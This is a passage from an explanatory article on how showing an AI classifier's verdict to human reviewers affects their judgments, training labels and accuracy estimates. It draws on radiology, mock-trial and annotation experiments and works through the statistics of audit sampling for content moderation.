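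The effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. When the program flagged one of these, 76% of judgments in the first group and 65% in the second marked it present. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked harder for anything life-threatening and relied less on the program's flags. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs a separate test.

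Radiologists who had entered a provisional judgment hardly ever changed it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, and the 70 were about 5% of the judgments that disagreed with the program. In 47 cases they added a finding that the program had flagged. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as if they had never seen the program's output. The provisional judgment protected them from the program's mistakes, but they gained very little from the program even though it was more accurate than they were.

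The first group seems to have treated disagreement with the program as a warning. When these radiologists marked a finding the program had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The rates varied a lot from person to person, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

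The similar times are surprising, since entering answers and then checking them against the program should take longer. But individual speeds ranged from about one minute per X-ray to more than six, so the study could have missed a difference of a minute. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or other X-ray views, and they knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

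### Mock trials with a wrong adviser

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger effects with members of the public. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three fictional defendants accused of homicide, making threats and trespassing. They read seven witness statements about each defendant, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also rated each defendant, and was right about the first two and wrong about the third.

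Each participant gave their own verdict on one screen, without seeing the system's rating, and on another screen saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it. Half gave their own verdict first, and half saw the rating first.

| | Judged first | Saw the rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict correct when the system was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own verdicts correct in both cases where the system was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
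| Correct after confirming or modifying the wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

A wrong rating nearly halved the share of people who judged the defendant correctly, and correct ratings helped by about as much. (The middle row looks low because people had to be right in both cases to count.)

The last row matters most for a company that plans to collect provisional judgments. Two-thirds of those who judged first had the right answer before they saw the wrong rating, but only 43.2% did afterwards. Their remaining advantage over the other group could be due to chance. A company may therefore lose most of the protection a first judgment gives against a wrong verdict unless it records that judgment and gives it some weight in the decision.

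Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first adopted the wrong rating, and 32 chose the correct answer. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. The system mostly made people unsure. In moderation, such doubt does less damage if an unsure reviewer can pass the item to someone more senior.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The system was wrong in three of the cases. When the statements pointed to innocence and the system suggested guilt, people who had judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for those who had seen the system's rating. When the statements pointed to guilt and the system suggested innocence, the average was 79.8 for those who had judged first and 70.8 for those who had seen the system's rating.

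When the system was right, seeing its rating first moved people only 2.0 to 3.5 points in the correct direction. A small benefit fits the data better than Agudo and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit seen in the first experiment had disappeared, because the two differences were significant when tested together, though not separately. The cases were also deliberately easy. People who already rate an innocent defendant at 19 out of 100 have much less room to improve with correct advice than to be misled by wrong advice, so harder cases might show a larger benefit.

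After making a provisional judgment, the radiologists changed fewer than 1% of their answers, whereas at least 17 of the 49 people who had judged the third defendant correctly gave up the right answer. Expertise probably explains some of this difference, but the screens also differed. A radiologist's own answers stayed in place unless the radiologist changed them. In the mock trials, people had to confirm or modify the system's rating, so the wrong rating became the starting point for their final answer. A company that wants reviewers to keep their first judgments should make those judgments the default.

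Agudo and colleagues copied the confirm-or-modify screen from RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. This low rate doesn't prove that officials rely on it too much, because they might agree for good reasons about the many prisoners it rates as low-risk.

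### Other experiments on order

Earlier studies had suggested that judging first reduces the harm from wrong advice. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. As Agudo and colleagues describe it, participants who gave an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it. Fogliato and colleagues call the improvement marginal. In a similar experiment published in 2021, Fogliato and others found no anchoring and no difference in accuracy.

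Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had answered before seeing it followed it less and made better choices than those who saw it before answering. No group avoided its influence completely, though.

The 2025 diagnosis experiment with colds, influenza and dengue can't show what effect a different order would have had, because all the participants gave their own answers first. They still revised those answers far more readily than the radiologists did.

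Suffel (2026), in *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, plans to test the effect of order directly in a forecasting task inspired by aviation. Participants will see the AI's advice either before or after making their own forecast, and some will also receive warnings about its accuracy. The paper has no results yet. Because participants will make repeated forecasts with a system that sometimes fails, the experiment could show whether the effect of order fades as people learn how far to trust the advice.

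Most of this evidence comes from people without relevant expertise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice, 20 of which used novices. Twenty of the 22 also asked participants for a judgment before showing them the advice, which the usual measures of reliance require. Researchers therefore know much more about how people revise an answer than about how they judge when they see the verdict from the start, which may be more common at work.

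### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the machine's verdict. It was about 5% for the radiologists.

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Suppose the nurse puts the risk of an answer at 80 out of 100, sees that the classifier puts it at 40, and changes her rating to 70. She has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the classifier, and 1 means she adopted its score. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis has the fraction upside down, which would make it impossible to calculate for anyone who ignored the advice.) The formula uses absolute distances, so it would also give 0.25 if she moved away from the classifier,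 to 90, and researchers have to check the direction too.

Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct, so researchers separate over-reliance from under-reliance. Suppose a reviewer and a classifier initially disagree about 100 answers, and the classifier is right on 60 of them. The reviewer then adopts the classifier's verdict on 30 of those 60 and on 10 of the other 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
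|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 40 switches ÷ 100 disagreements | 40% |
| Over-reliance | 10 wrong verdicts accepted ÷ 40 wrong verdicts | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 30 correct verdicts rejected ÷ 60 correct verdicts | 50% |

A reviewer who switched to 40 of the 60 correct verdicts and none of the wrong ones would have the same switch fraction but make far fewer mistakes. Papers also use different denominators, so two studies can report very different levels of over-reliance for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis, for example, divide both kinds of error by all initial disagreements, which would give 10% and 30% here.

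A company that always shows the verdict before the reviewer judges can't calculate any of these figures, because it never learns what the reviewer would have decided alone. A reviewer who agrees with a correct flag may have followed it or may have recognised the problem independently. To find out, the company could hide the verdict on a random share of items and compare reviewers' decisions on those items with their decisions on the rest.

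### When following advice is reasonable

People can change their answers after seeing advice without being biased. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this objection to a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether students would pass a course, with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions that seemed to confirm this. In the first experiment's main test, they then reversed some of the AI's predictions, which reduced its accuracy to 58%.

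In a second experiment, also with a weakened AI, people without advice did better than people with advice on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers called this anchoring bias. Collins points out that people with advice did better on the questions the AI got right, and that overall accuracy was about the same with or without advice. To do as well as the unassisted group on the AI's mistakes, people with advice would have had to ignore advice they had good reason to believe.

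Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time alone and makes errors independently of the AI. If the AI is 85% accurate, it is right in about 75% of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions, so someone who knows nothing else about the question should switch every time. If the AI is only 58% accurate, it is right in about 43% of disagreements, and the person should keep their own answer. Switching would therefore be the right policy given the accuracy the researchers stated, but not given the AI's actual accuracy in their test.

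The objection applies less well to the X-ray study. The radiologists could see the scores, so they knew that a finding with a triangle might have scored only slightly higher than one without. The triangle showed where the developers had set the threshold, but the radiologists would have known that after a few X-rays anyway. Treating a score of 0.60 so differently from 0.59 is hard to justify. In the mock trials, the statements also pointed clearly to the correct answer, so following the system meant discounting good evidence. But nobody had told participants how accurate the system was, and it had been right twice, so some loss of confidence was reasonable.

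Collins goes further, arguing that people usually follow good advice too little. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) provide recent support in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave its verdict on each car, and participants did not record their own judgment first.

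Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting a correct verdict in 20.8% of all trials and a wrong one in 9.7%. Their overrides therefore introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. Participants were right 63.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every verdict.

They had some ability to spot the AI's mistakes. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, people who overrode it at random would have introduced three errors for each one they corrected. They actually introduced about 2.1, which was better than chance, but overriding still added more errors than it removed.

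The result depends heavily on how often the verdicts are right. In the 100,000-output example, only 15% of the classifier's flags are correct, so a reviewer who overrode those flags at random would correct more than five errors for each one they introduced. The car buyers should have followed the AI more, but a reviewer with a queue of flagged outputs should expect to reject most of the flags.

### The break-even point

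Showing the verdict first tends to help when the classifier is right and do harm when it is wrong, so the better order depends partly on how often the classifier is right.

Fogliato and colleagues report the necessary figures for findings on which they expected experts to agree, where the correct answers are most reliable:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the verdict shown first | 96% | 62% |
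| Accuracy with a provisional judgment | 94% | 66% |

Showing the verdict first gains 2 percentage points when the program is right and loses 4 when it is wrong. If *q* is the share of verdicts that are right, showing it first wins when:

2 × *q* > 4 × (1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is more than two-thirds. If the program were right half the time, accuracy would be 79% with the verdict shown first and 80% with a provisional judgment. If the program were right 94% of the time, accuracy would be 94.0% and 92.3%, respectively.

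These differences are within sampling error. The gain of 2 points has a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) of about 1.4 points, and the loss of 4 has one of about 4.5. If both true values were one standard error more favourable to the provisional judgment, the break-even point would rise from 67% to about 94%. If they were one standard error less favourable, there would be no loss, and showing the verdict first would always be better. The method is useful, but these estimates are too imprecise for any company to adopt two-thirds as its threshold.

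Based on the ratings in Agudo and colleagues' second experiment, the break-even accuracy would be higher, at about 78%. Wrong advice moved people's ratings about 9.6 points in the wrong direction on average, while correct advice moved them about 2.8 points in the right one. The system was right in only two-thirds of the cases, so showing its rating first made people slightly less accurate overall.

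Accuracy weights a missed finding and a false alarm equally. In the X-ray figures, the advantage of showing a correct verdict first came entirely from fewer false alarms. Radiologists who saw the correct verdict first missed 11% of the findings that were present, compared with 8% in the provisional-judgment group, though this difference could also be chance. A company that fears harmful releases far more than wrongful blocks should still calculate the break-even point from how much harm each type of error does, rather than from accuracy.

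Whether the classifier's accuracy is above the break-even point also depends on which items the reviewer receives. In the 100,000-output example, the classifier is correct on 95% of all outputs. If the X-ray figures applied here, the company should show the verdict first to reviewers who read every output. But most of the classifier's flags are wrong, so its accuracy on flagged outputs is far below any of these break-even points. For a filter-first queue, the company should therefore use the classifier's accuracy on flagged outputs instead of its overall accuracy.

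### Changing the review screen

A company that wants the classifier's help without too much of its influence has several options. For an answer about a child's medicine, the nurse might see the following:

| Design | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| Provisional judgment | The score, after she has entered a verdict that she can revise |
| Verdict on request | The score, if she clicks for it |
| Verdict only on disagreement | The score, if her verdict differs from the classifier's |
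| Evidence without a verdict | Details that point towards "safe" or "unsafe", but no score |
| Fixed formula | No score, because the company combines the two verdicts itself |

Asking for a provisional judgment first has the most direct evidence behind it. Its main risk with experts is that they will ignore the classifier, as the radiologists did. Radiologists who entered a provisional judgment also rated the program's speed lower, at an average of 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that going back over finished work feels like an interruption. For the opposite arrangement, in which the verdict appears at once, they propose requiring radiologists who disagree with a confident verdict on a critical finding to write down their reasons or get a second opinion. Some child welfare hotlines similarly require staff to get a supervisor's approval before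 dismissing a call that the system rates as high-risk.

Showing the verdict only on request saves time when the reviewer doesn't need help. Fogliato and colleagues describe research in which designs of this kind improved people's decisions and made them rely less on the AI, but slowed them down. Le and colleagues add that people trusted the AI less. But reviewers who are confidently wrong have no reason to ask for the verdict. If the nurse misreads a dose and feels sure the answer is safe, a score of 0.95 for "unsafe" will stay hidden.

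Showing the verdict only on disagreement closes that gap. Fogliato and colleagues mention this design for future work but did not test it. In their study, it would have interrupted radiologists for about four of the 33 findings on each X-ray. The reviewer would still learn the classifier's verdict on every item, since no alert means the two answers match, but only after giving a first answer.

The drawback is that most alerts may be wrong. If one reviewer read all 100,000 outputs in the running example and made errors independently of the classifier, they would disagree about 6,992. The classifier would have flagged 5,031 outputs that the reviewer had passed. Only 180 of those, or one in 28, would be harmful. After a few dozen false alerts, the reviewer might start dismissing every alert. A reviewer who instead gave in to every alert would do no better than the classifier alone, catching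 100 more harmful outputs than they would have without alerts but wrongly blocking 2,970 more harmless ones. The company could reduce the problem by showing an alert only when the classifier's score is very high.

Evidence without a verdict takes a different approach. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but no prediction. The program measured each piece of evidence by how much more common a feature, such as good construction, was in one price range than in the others:

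weight of evidence = log(probability of the feature in this price range ÷ probability in the other ranges)

A positive weight supports the price range and a negative one counts against it. People who saw the evidence for every range made better decisions than those who saw the prediction. They relied less on wrong predictions, but also slightly less on correct ones.

This may not work as well when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose 40% of unsafe answers about infants recommend a drink other than milk, and 10% of safe ones do. The feature then has a weight of about 1.4 for "unsafe" and the exact opposite, about −1.4, for "safe". The nurse can see which verdict most of the evidence supports, so she more or less knows the classifier's verdict. The design seems better suited to choosing between several policy categories, such as harassment, hate speech and spam.

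Showing evidence is also different from showing an argument for the AI's conclusion. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested such arguments with 228 people screening 48 real entries to a competition for health projects. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, recommended passing or failing each entry. Screeners followed its recommendation on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when it came with a written rationale, but the rationale made no difference on objective criteria. Subjective criteria have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the extra agreement improved the decisions.

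In the used-car experiment, which had correct answers, some participants also saw separate AI verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. They accepted more of the correct advice (74.7% vs. 69.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% vs. 41.9%). They treated a match between the two verdicts as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. A moderation screen that shows several scores from related classifiers could mislead reviewers in the same way.

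With a fixed formula, the reviewer never sees the classifier's verdict, so it can't influence their judgment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. People and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered separately and rated their confidence. A rule then chose one of the two answers, for example the person's when the model's confidence was low.

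On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect rule for combining them could have reached only about 78%. The rule used gained very little because the model's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong. The participants were members of the public answering questions that included graduate-level science, so specialist reviewers might have contributed more.

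A formula can do better when the company knows how often each check is wrong. In the running example, if the two checks err independently, 88% of the outputs flagged by both are harmful, compared with about 4% of those flagged by just one. If releasing a harmful output is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block only when both checks flag the output. Blocking when either check flags it becomes the better rule once releasing a harmful output is about 27 times as bad. The company can do this calculation only if it knows the reviewer's own error rates, which it can't measure from verdicts that the classifier has already influenced.

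## What each order does to labels and accuracy estimates

When a reviewer blocks or releases an output, the company usually stores the verdict as a label. It later uses those labels to retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy. The order of the checks therefore affects future versions of the classifier as well as today's decisions. Disclosure can change the labels, and selection determines which outputs get one. For example, the water answer that scored 0.40 never gets a label in a filter-first system.

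### Labels that follow the classifier

Suppose a reviewer working blind would agree with the classifier on 80 of 100 items. The company then shows the verdict first, and the reviewer adopts it in half of the 20 disagreements. Measured agreement rises to 90%, although the classifier hasn't improved. In general:

measured agreement = blind agreement + (1 − blind agreement) × share of disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the verdict

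The labels may still have become more accurate, if the classifier was right about most of the items on which the reviewer deferred to it. But the 90% is not evidence of that, because reviewers who deferred to a worse classifier would also raise its score.

The effect can be much larger in a queue of flagged outputs, where most of the flags are wrong. The table shows what happens to the labels in the 100,000-output example, where 15% of the 5,850 flagged outputs are harmful, if the reviewer would otherwise make errors independently of the classifier:

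| Disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the flag | Outputs labelled harmful | Share of those labels that are correct | Share of flags that appear correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 819 | 88% | 14% |
| 5% | about 1,070 | 68% | 18% |
| 50% | about 3,330 | 24% | 57% |

The radiologists in the X-ray experiment recorded a provisional judgment first and then deferred in about 5% of disagreements. Even that rate would noticeably damage the training labels here, because so many flags are wrong. Reviewers who know that most flags are wrong are unlikely to defer in 50% of disagreements, but if they did, a classifier whose flags are 15% correct would appear to be right more than half the time.

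Labels like these also favour the current classifier over its replacement. If the current classifier wrongly flagged a post and the reviewer agreed, a replacement that correctly passes the post will appear to have made a mistake.

### Experiments with suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far this happens when people review labels suggested by a language model. They had 410 online workers make more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels to a quote, such as "employers" as an influence on a health decision or "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines.

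Five annotators judged each quote in each condition. One group saw no suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw them with a note that they came from AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the interface. The researchers counted a label as the crowd's decision if at least three of the five chose it.

| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
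|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three annotators also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the crowd's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

(The last two figures with suggestions come from the group that saw plain "Suggested tags".)

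The suggestions saved no time, though annotators who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators felt they understood the task better but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before.

GPT-4's labels stayed the same, so its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the human labels changed. Its score on the label for trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Conclusions about the speakers would have changed too. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions when people labelled without the suggestions, but tied for second when they had them.

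The majority vote did not remove the model's influence and may have amplified it. Suppose each of the five annotators has a 45% chance of choosing a certain label without a suggestion and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. If they decide separately, the suggestion raises the chance that at least three choose that label from 41% to 84%. Voting cancels mistakes that people make for different reasons, but all five annotators saw the same suggestion.

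When people saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 instead, that model's F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people. Using one model to check the other would therefore have missed much of the difference between models and people.

The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because unassisted annotators agreed only weakly or moderately, and someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. Schroeder and colleagues also note that online workers may be easier to sway than specialists.

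*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with specialists, found a similar shift. Four policy experts assigned 20 topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one transcript alone and on another with GPT-4's labels already in place. The experts' agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 0.44 without its labels and 0.72 with them.

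| | Agreement with GPT-4, alone | Agreement with GPT-4, assisted | Words per minute, alone | Words per minute, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| Expert 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| Expert 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| Expert 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

GPT-4's sensitivity was 57.7% when scored against the unassisted labels and 79.5% when scored against the assisted labels. The share of its labels that were correct rose from 44.0% to 71.4%.

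Choi and colleagues report that average speed rose by 133.5%, from 96.4 to 225.0 words a minute. They left out the fourth expert, who was interrupted, and including that expert would reduce the gain to about 64%. Suggestions may save more time on an hour-long transcript than on a short quote, but four people and four transcripts are too few to say by how much. The experts also worked on different transcripts with and without help, so the individual changes partly reflect differences between the transcripts.

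GPT-4's suggestions had influenced the experts in a different way at an earlier stage, when they drew up the list of topics. Two of them started from 22 topics that GPT-4 had proposed, and mostly merged or deleted topics instead of adding their own. The other two worked without suggestions. The final list, agreed on by all four, had 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had not proposed in any form, such as policing and surveillance. A moderation team that asks a model to propose its policy categories could end up with no label for a kind of harm the model left out.

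Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 that newer models have since replaced. A more accurate model would probably give people better suggestions, but scoring it against labels it had influenced would still overstate its accuracy.

### Misses that leave no record

Hiding the verdict doesn't help with outputs that no reviewer sees. In the 100,000-output example, the classifier's true sensitivity is 90%. But if the company filters first, every reviewed output has a flag, whether it is harmful or harmless, so the measured sensitivity is 100% and the measured specificity is 0%. If the classifier had caught only half of the harmful outputs, its measured sensitivity would still be 100%.

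The company can learn from the reviewed outputs how often a flag is correct. It could retrain the filter on these labels to reduce false alarms, but it would have no examples of the harm the filter missed.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors are more likely to check the diagnosis of patients who test positive than of those who test negative. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that shines light through the breast. Of 900 women tested, only 88 had a biopsy. The test's sensitivity was 79% among those 88 women and about 29% after correction for the bias.

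The correction gives each biopsied patient a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a patient with her test result had a biopsy. The published rates imply these numbers:

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Women tested | 67 | 833 |
| Women biopsied | 37 | 51 |
| Cancers found | 26 | 7 |
| Weight of each biopsied woman | 1.8 | 16.3 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 47 | 114 |

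The corrected sensitivity is 47 ÷ (47 + 114), or 29%. The estimate of 114 missed cancers is based on only seven women, so it is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is 13% to 45%.

*Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* gives an equivalent formula by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, which estimates the rate of disease separately among positive and negative results. For a moderation classifier, it becomes:

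sensitivity = harmful flagged outputs ÷ (harmful flagged outputs + cleared outputs × harmful share of the cleared outputs reviewed)

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* states that the method assumes a patient's true condition affects the chance of verification only through the test result and other recorded information. In the breast cancer data, doctors may have ordered a biopsy after a negative test because they could feel a lump. If so, cancer was more common among the 51 biopsied women than among the other 782 with negative tests. The correction would then overestimate the number of missed cancers, and the true sensitivity would be higher than 29%.

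Every kind of item must also have some chance of review, a condition that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls strict overlap. A purely filter-first system fails this condition because reviewers never read the outputs that the filter clears, and weighting the existing labels can't make up for the missing ones.

### When people decide which labels exist

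Machine-learning researchers study a closely related issue called the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and others, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the other fields with this problem.

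D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a lender. If a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have rejected, repayment records showed who was right. If the officer had rejected an application that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Without further assumptions, the lender could only calculate a best and a worst case, by supposing that all of those applicants would have repaid or that all would have defaulted.

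A moderation company is in a better position than the lender because it can still have someone read a cleared output. Suppose a new version of the classifier flags 1,000 outputs that the old version cleared. Before anyone reads them, the number of harmful ones could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. Reading them takes a little over eight hours. The company can then tell which version catches more harmful outputs, because it already has labels for the outputs that only the old version flagged. It doesn't need to know how many harmful outputs both versions miss.

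User reports bring some cleared posts to reviewers, but they are not a random sample. Users know things that aren't in the text, and this can distort what a classifier learns. Suppose 1% of polite-looking posts are harmful because they contain a threat that only the recipient would recognise. Reviewers read half of those posts, because recipients report them, but only 1% of the other polite-looking posts. Among the reviewed ones, the odds of harm are:

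(1 ÷ 99) × (50% ÷ 1%) = 0.51

The polite-looking posts that were reviewed had a 34% chance of being harmful, compared with about 0.5% for those that nobody reviewed. If reviewers read every insulting post and found 20% of them harmful, a classifier trained on the reviewed posts would rank polite-looking posts as riskier than insulting ones.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found signs of such a reversal in heart disease. They trained three models on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors can find this out only through an invasive test, and they sometimes order one for a patient with a normal electrocardiogram because of symptoms that aren't in the model's input.

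The researchers measured how often each model ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones. The untested patients had no test result, so the researchers used serious heart problems or death within 30 days as the outcome instead. That change could explain part of the drop, but it doesn't easily explain scores below 0.5. Models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on an electrocardiogram still scored about 0.7 among untested patients.

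Weighting can't fully correct for unrecorded information. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when all the relevant information is recorded. They suggest using experts' consistent decisions to fill in some of the missing labels. This could help with routine posts, but it would also preserve any mistake the experts share.

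### What an audit sample costs

An audit sample avoids the problem of unrecorded reasons because it selects items at random rather than by a person's judgment. In the 100,000-output example, the classifier clears 94,150 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A random 1% of the cleared outputs is about 942, which take just under eight hours to read and include one harmful output on average.

Each of the 100 missed outputs has a 1% chance of being sampled, so the sample will contain one on average, which is very few to base an estimate on. The chance that it contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

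| Harmful outputs in the sample | Probability | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 18% | 200 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 300 or more | 75% or less |

The classifier could have missed harmful outputs even if the sample contained none. If it had missed 300, the sample would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them, so the company could say with 95% confidence only that the sensitivity was above about 75%.

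A 10% sample would contain ten harmful outputs on average and would usually give a sensitivity estimate between about 87% and 93%. But it would take 78 hours to read, compared with 49 for the entire queue of flagged outputs. If the company handles 100,000 outputs a week, it could instead combine ten weekly samples of 1%, as long as the classifier, the policy and the kinds of outputs stay much the same.

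These figures assume the auditor is always right. When harm is this rare, even a careful reviewer's false alarms can badly distort the sensitivity estimate. The reviewer in the example wrongly marks 2% of harmless outputs as harmful, or about 19 of the 941 in the sample. The company would see about 20 apparent misses, only one of them real, and would estimate the classifier's sensitivity at about 29%.

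Having two more people read each of those 20 outputs and going with the majority would reduce the expected number of false alarms from 19 to less than one, if their errors are independent. That is still close to the number of real misses, so a senior reviewer should look at any outputs the majority still flags.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Outputs that score just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those with very low scores, so a company can sample them more heavily. Suppose 5,000 of the cleared outputs scored just below the threshold, and these contain 60 of the 100 misses. The unsafe images that Bluesky's filter missed were split similarly. The company reads 500 of these 5,000 outputs and 442 of the other 89,150, which takes the same time as before.

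It should now find about six harmful outputs instead of one. To estimate the total number of misses, it has to weight each near miss in the sample as 10 outputs and each of the others as about 202, which makes the estimate correct on average. Using the unweighted rate of six in 942 would wrongly imply about 620 misses in total.

This split makes the estimated number of misses only slightly more precise. The standard error falls from about 100 to 93, because each harmful output found among the low scores adds 202 to the estimate. A more even split, with 212 near misses and 730 others, would reduce the standard error to about 79 but find only about three harmful outputs. If 90 of the 100 misses had scored near the threshold, the original split would have reduced it to 54. The best design therefore depends on whether the company mainly wants examples for retraining or an accurate count, and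 on how often the classifier gives harmful outputs low scores. The company should never stop sampling the low scores, because it would find problems there such as a new slang term that the classifier has never seen.

### Keeping blind labels apart

A company can avoid both contaminated labels and missing ones by setting aside a small random part of its work:

1. Software selects the items at random from both flagged and cleared outputs, and stores each item's probability of selection.
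2. The reviewer gets them mixed into the normal queue, with no score and nothing to show that they belong to the sample.
3. The software saves the reviewer's verdict before it displays the classifier's.
4. If the reviewer then changes the verdict, the software saves the new one separately and keeps the original.
5. The company uses the blind labels only for evaluation. It can train the classifier on the assisted labels, provided it records which version's verdict the reviewer saw.

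Keeping the blind labels out of training matters because a classifier can learn the answers to particular items. It would then score well on those items without being any better on new ones.

In the running example, the company might select 585 of the flagged outputs and 942 of the cleared ones. Reviewers have to read the flagged ones anyway, so only the cleared ones add work, which takes eight hours. A second blind reading of all 1,527 outputs would add almost 13 hours, and sending disagreements to a third person would add less than one. Together, these steps would add about 21 hours to the usual 49. Having people read every output before the classifier runs would also avoid both problems, but it would take 833 hours.

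In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process at Duolingo, a language-learning company. Duolingo labels sentences by who might say them, such as a child, a parent or a vegetarian. Annotators judged each sentence before considering any model's output, a choice the paper supports with research on the influence of suggestions. A senior expert then checked random samples, along with selected cases where the annotator and a model disagreed.

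Checking disagreements is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it can inflate the classifier's score even when every first judgment is blind. If a reviewer and a classifier agree on 80% of items and an expert sides with the classifier in half of the disagreements, agreement rises to 90%, just as it did when the reviewer saw the verdict first. This time the rise may be justified if the expert is right, but nobody has looked for errors that the reviewer and classifier share, so the random checks are also necessary. Duolingo's expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it, which should also limit the drift towards the model.

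Gao and colleagues chose about two disagreements for every agreement when selecting sentences to relabel. A model's accuracy on such a set will usually be lower than on ordinary sentences, so a company would have to reweight the results before quoting them as the model's overall accuracy. Gao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to help expand the labelling guidelines, and experts reviewed its suggestions. A model can therefore influence the labels through the guidelines even when annotators never see its verdicts.

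### When competent reviewers disagree

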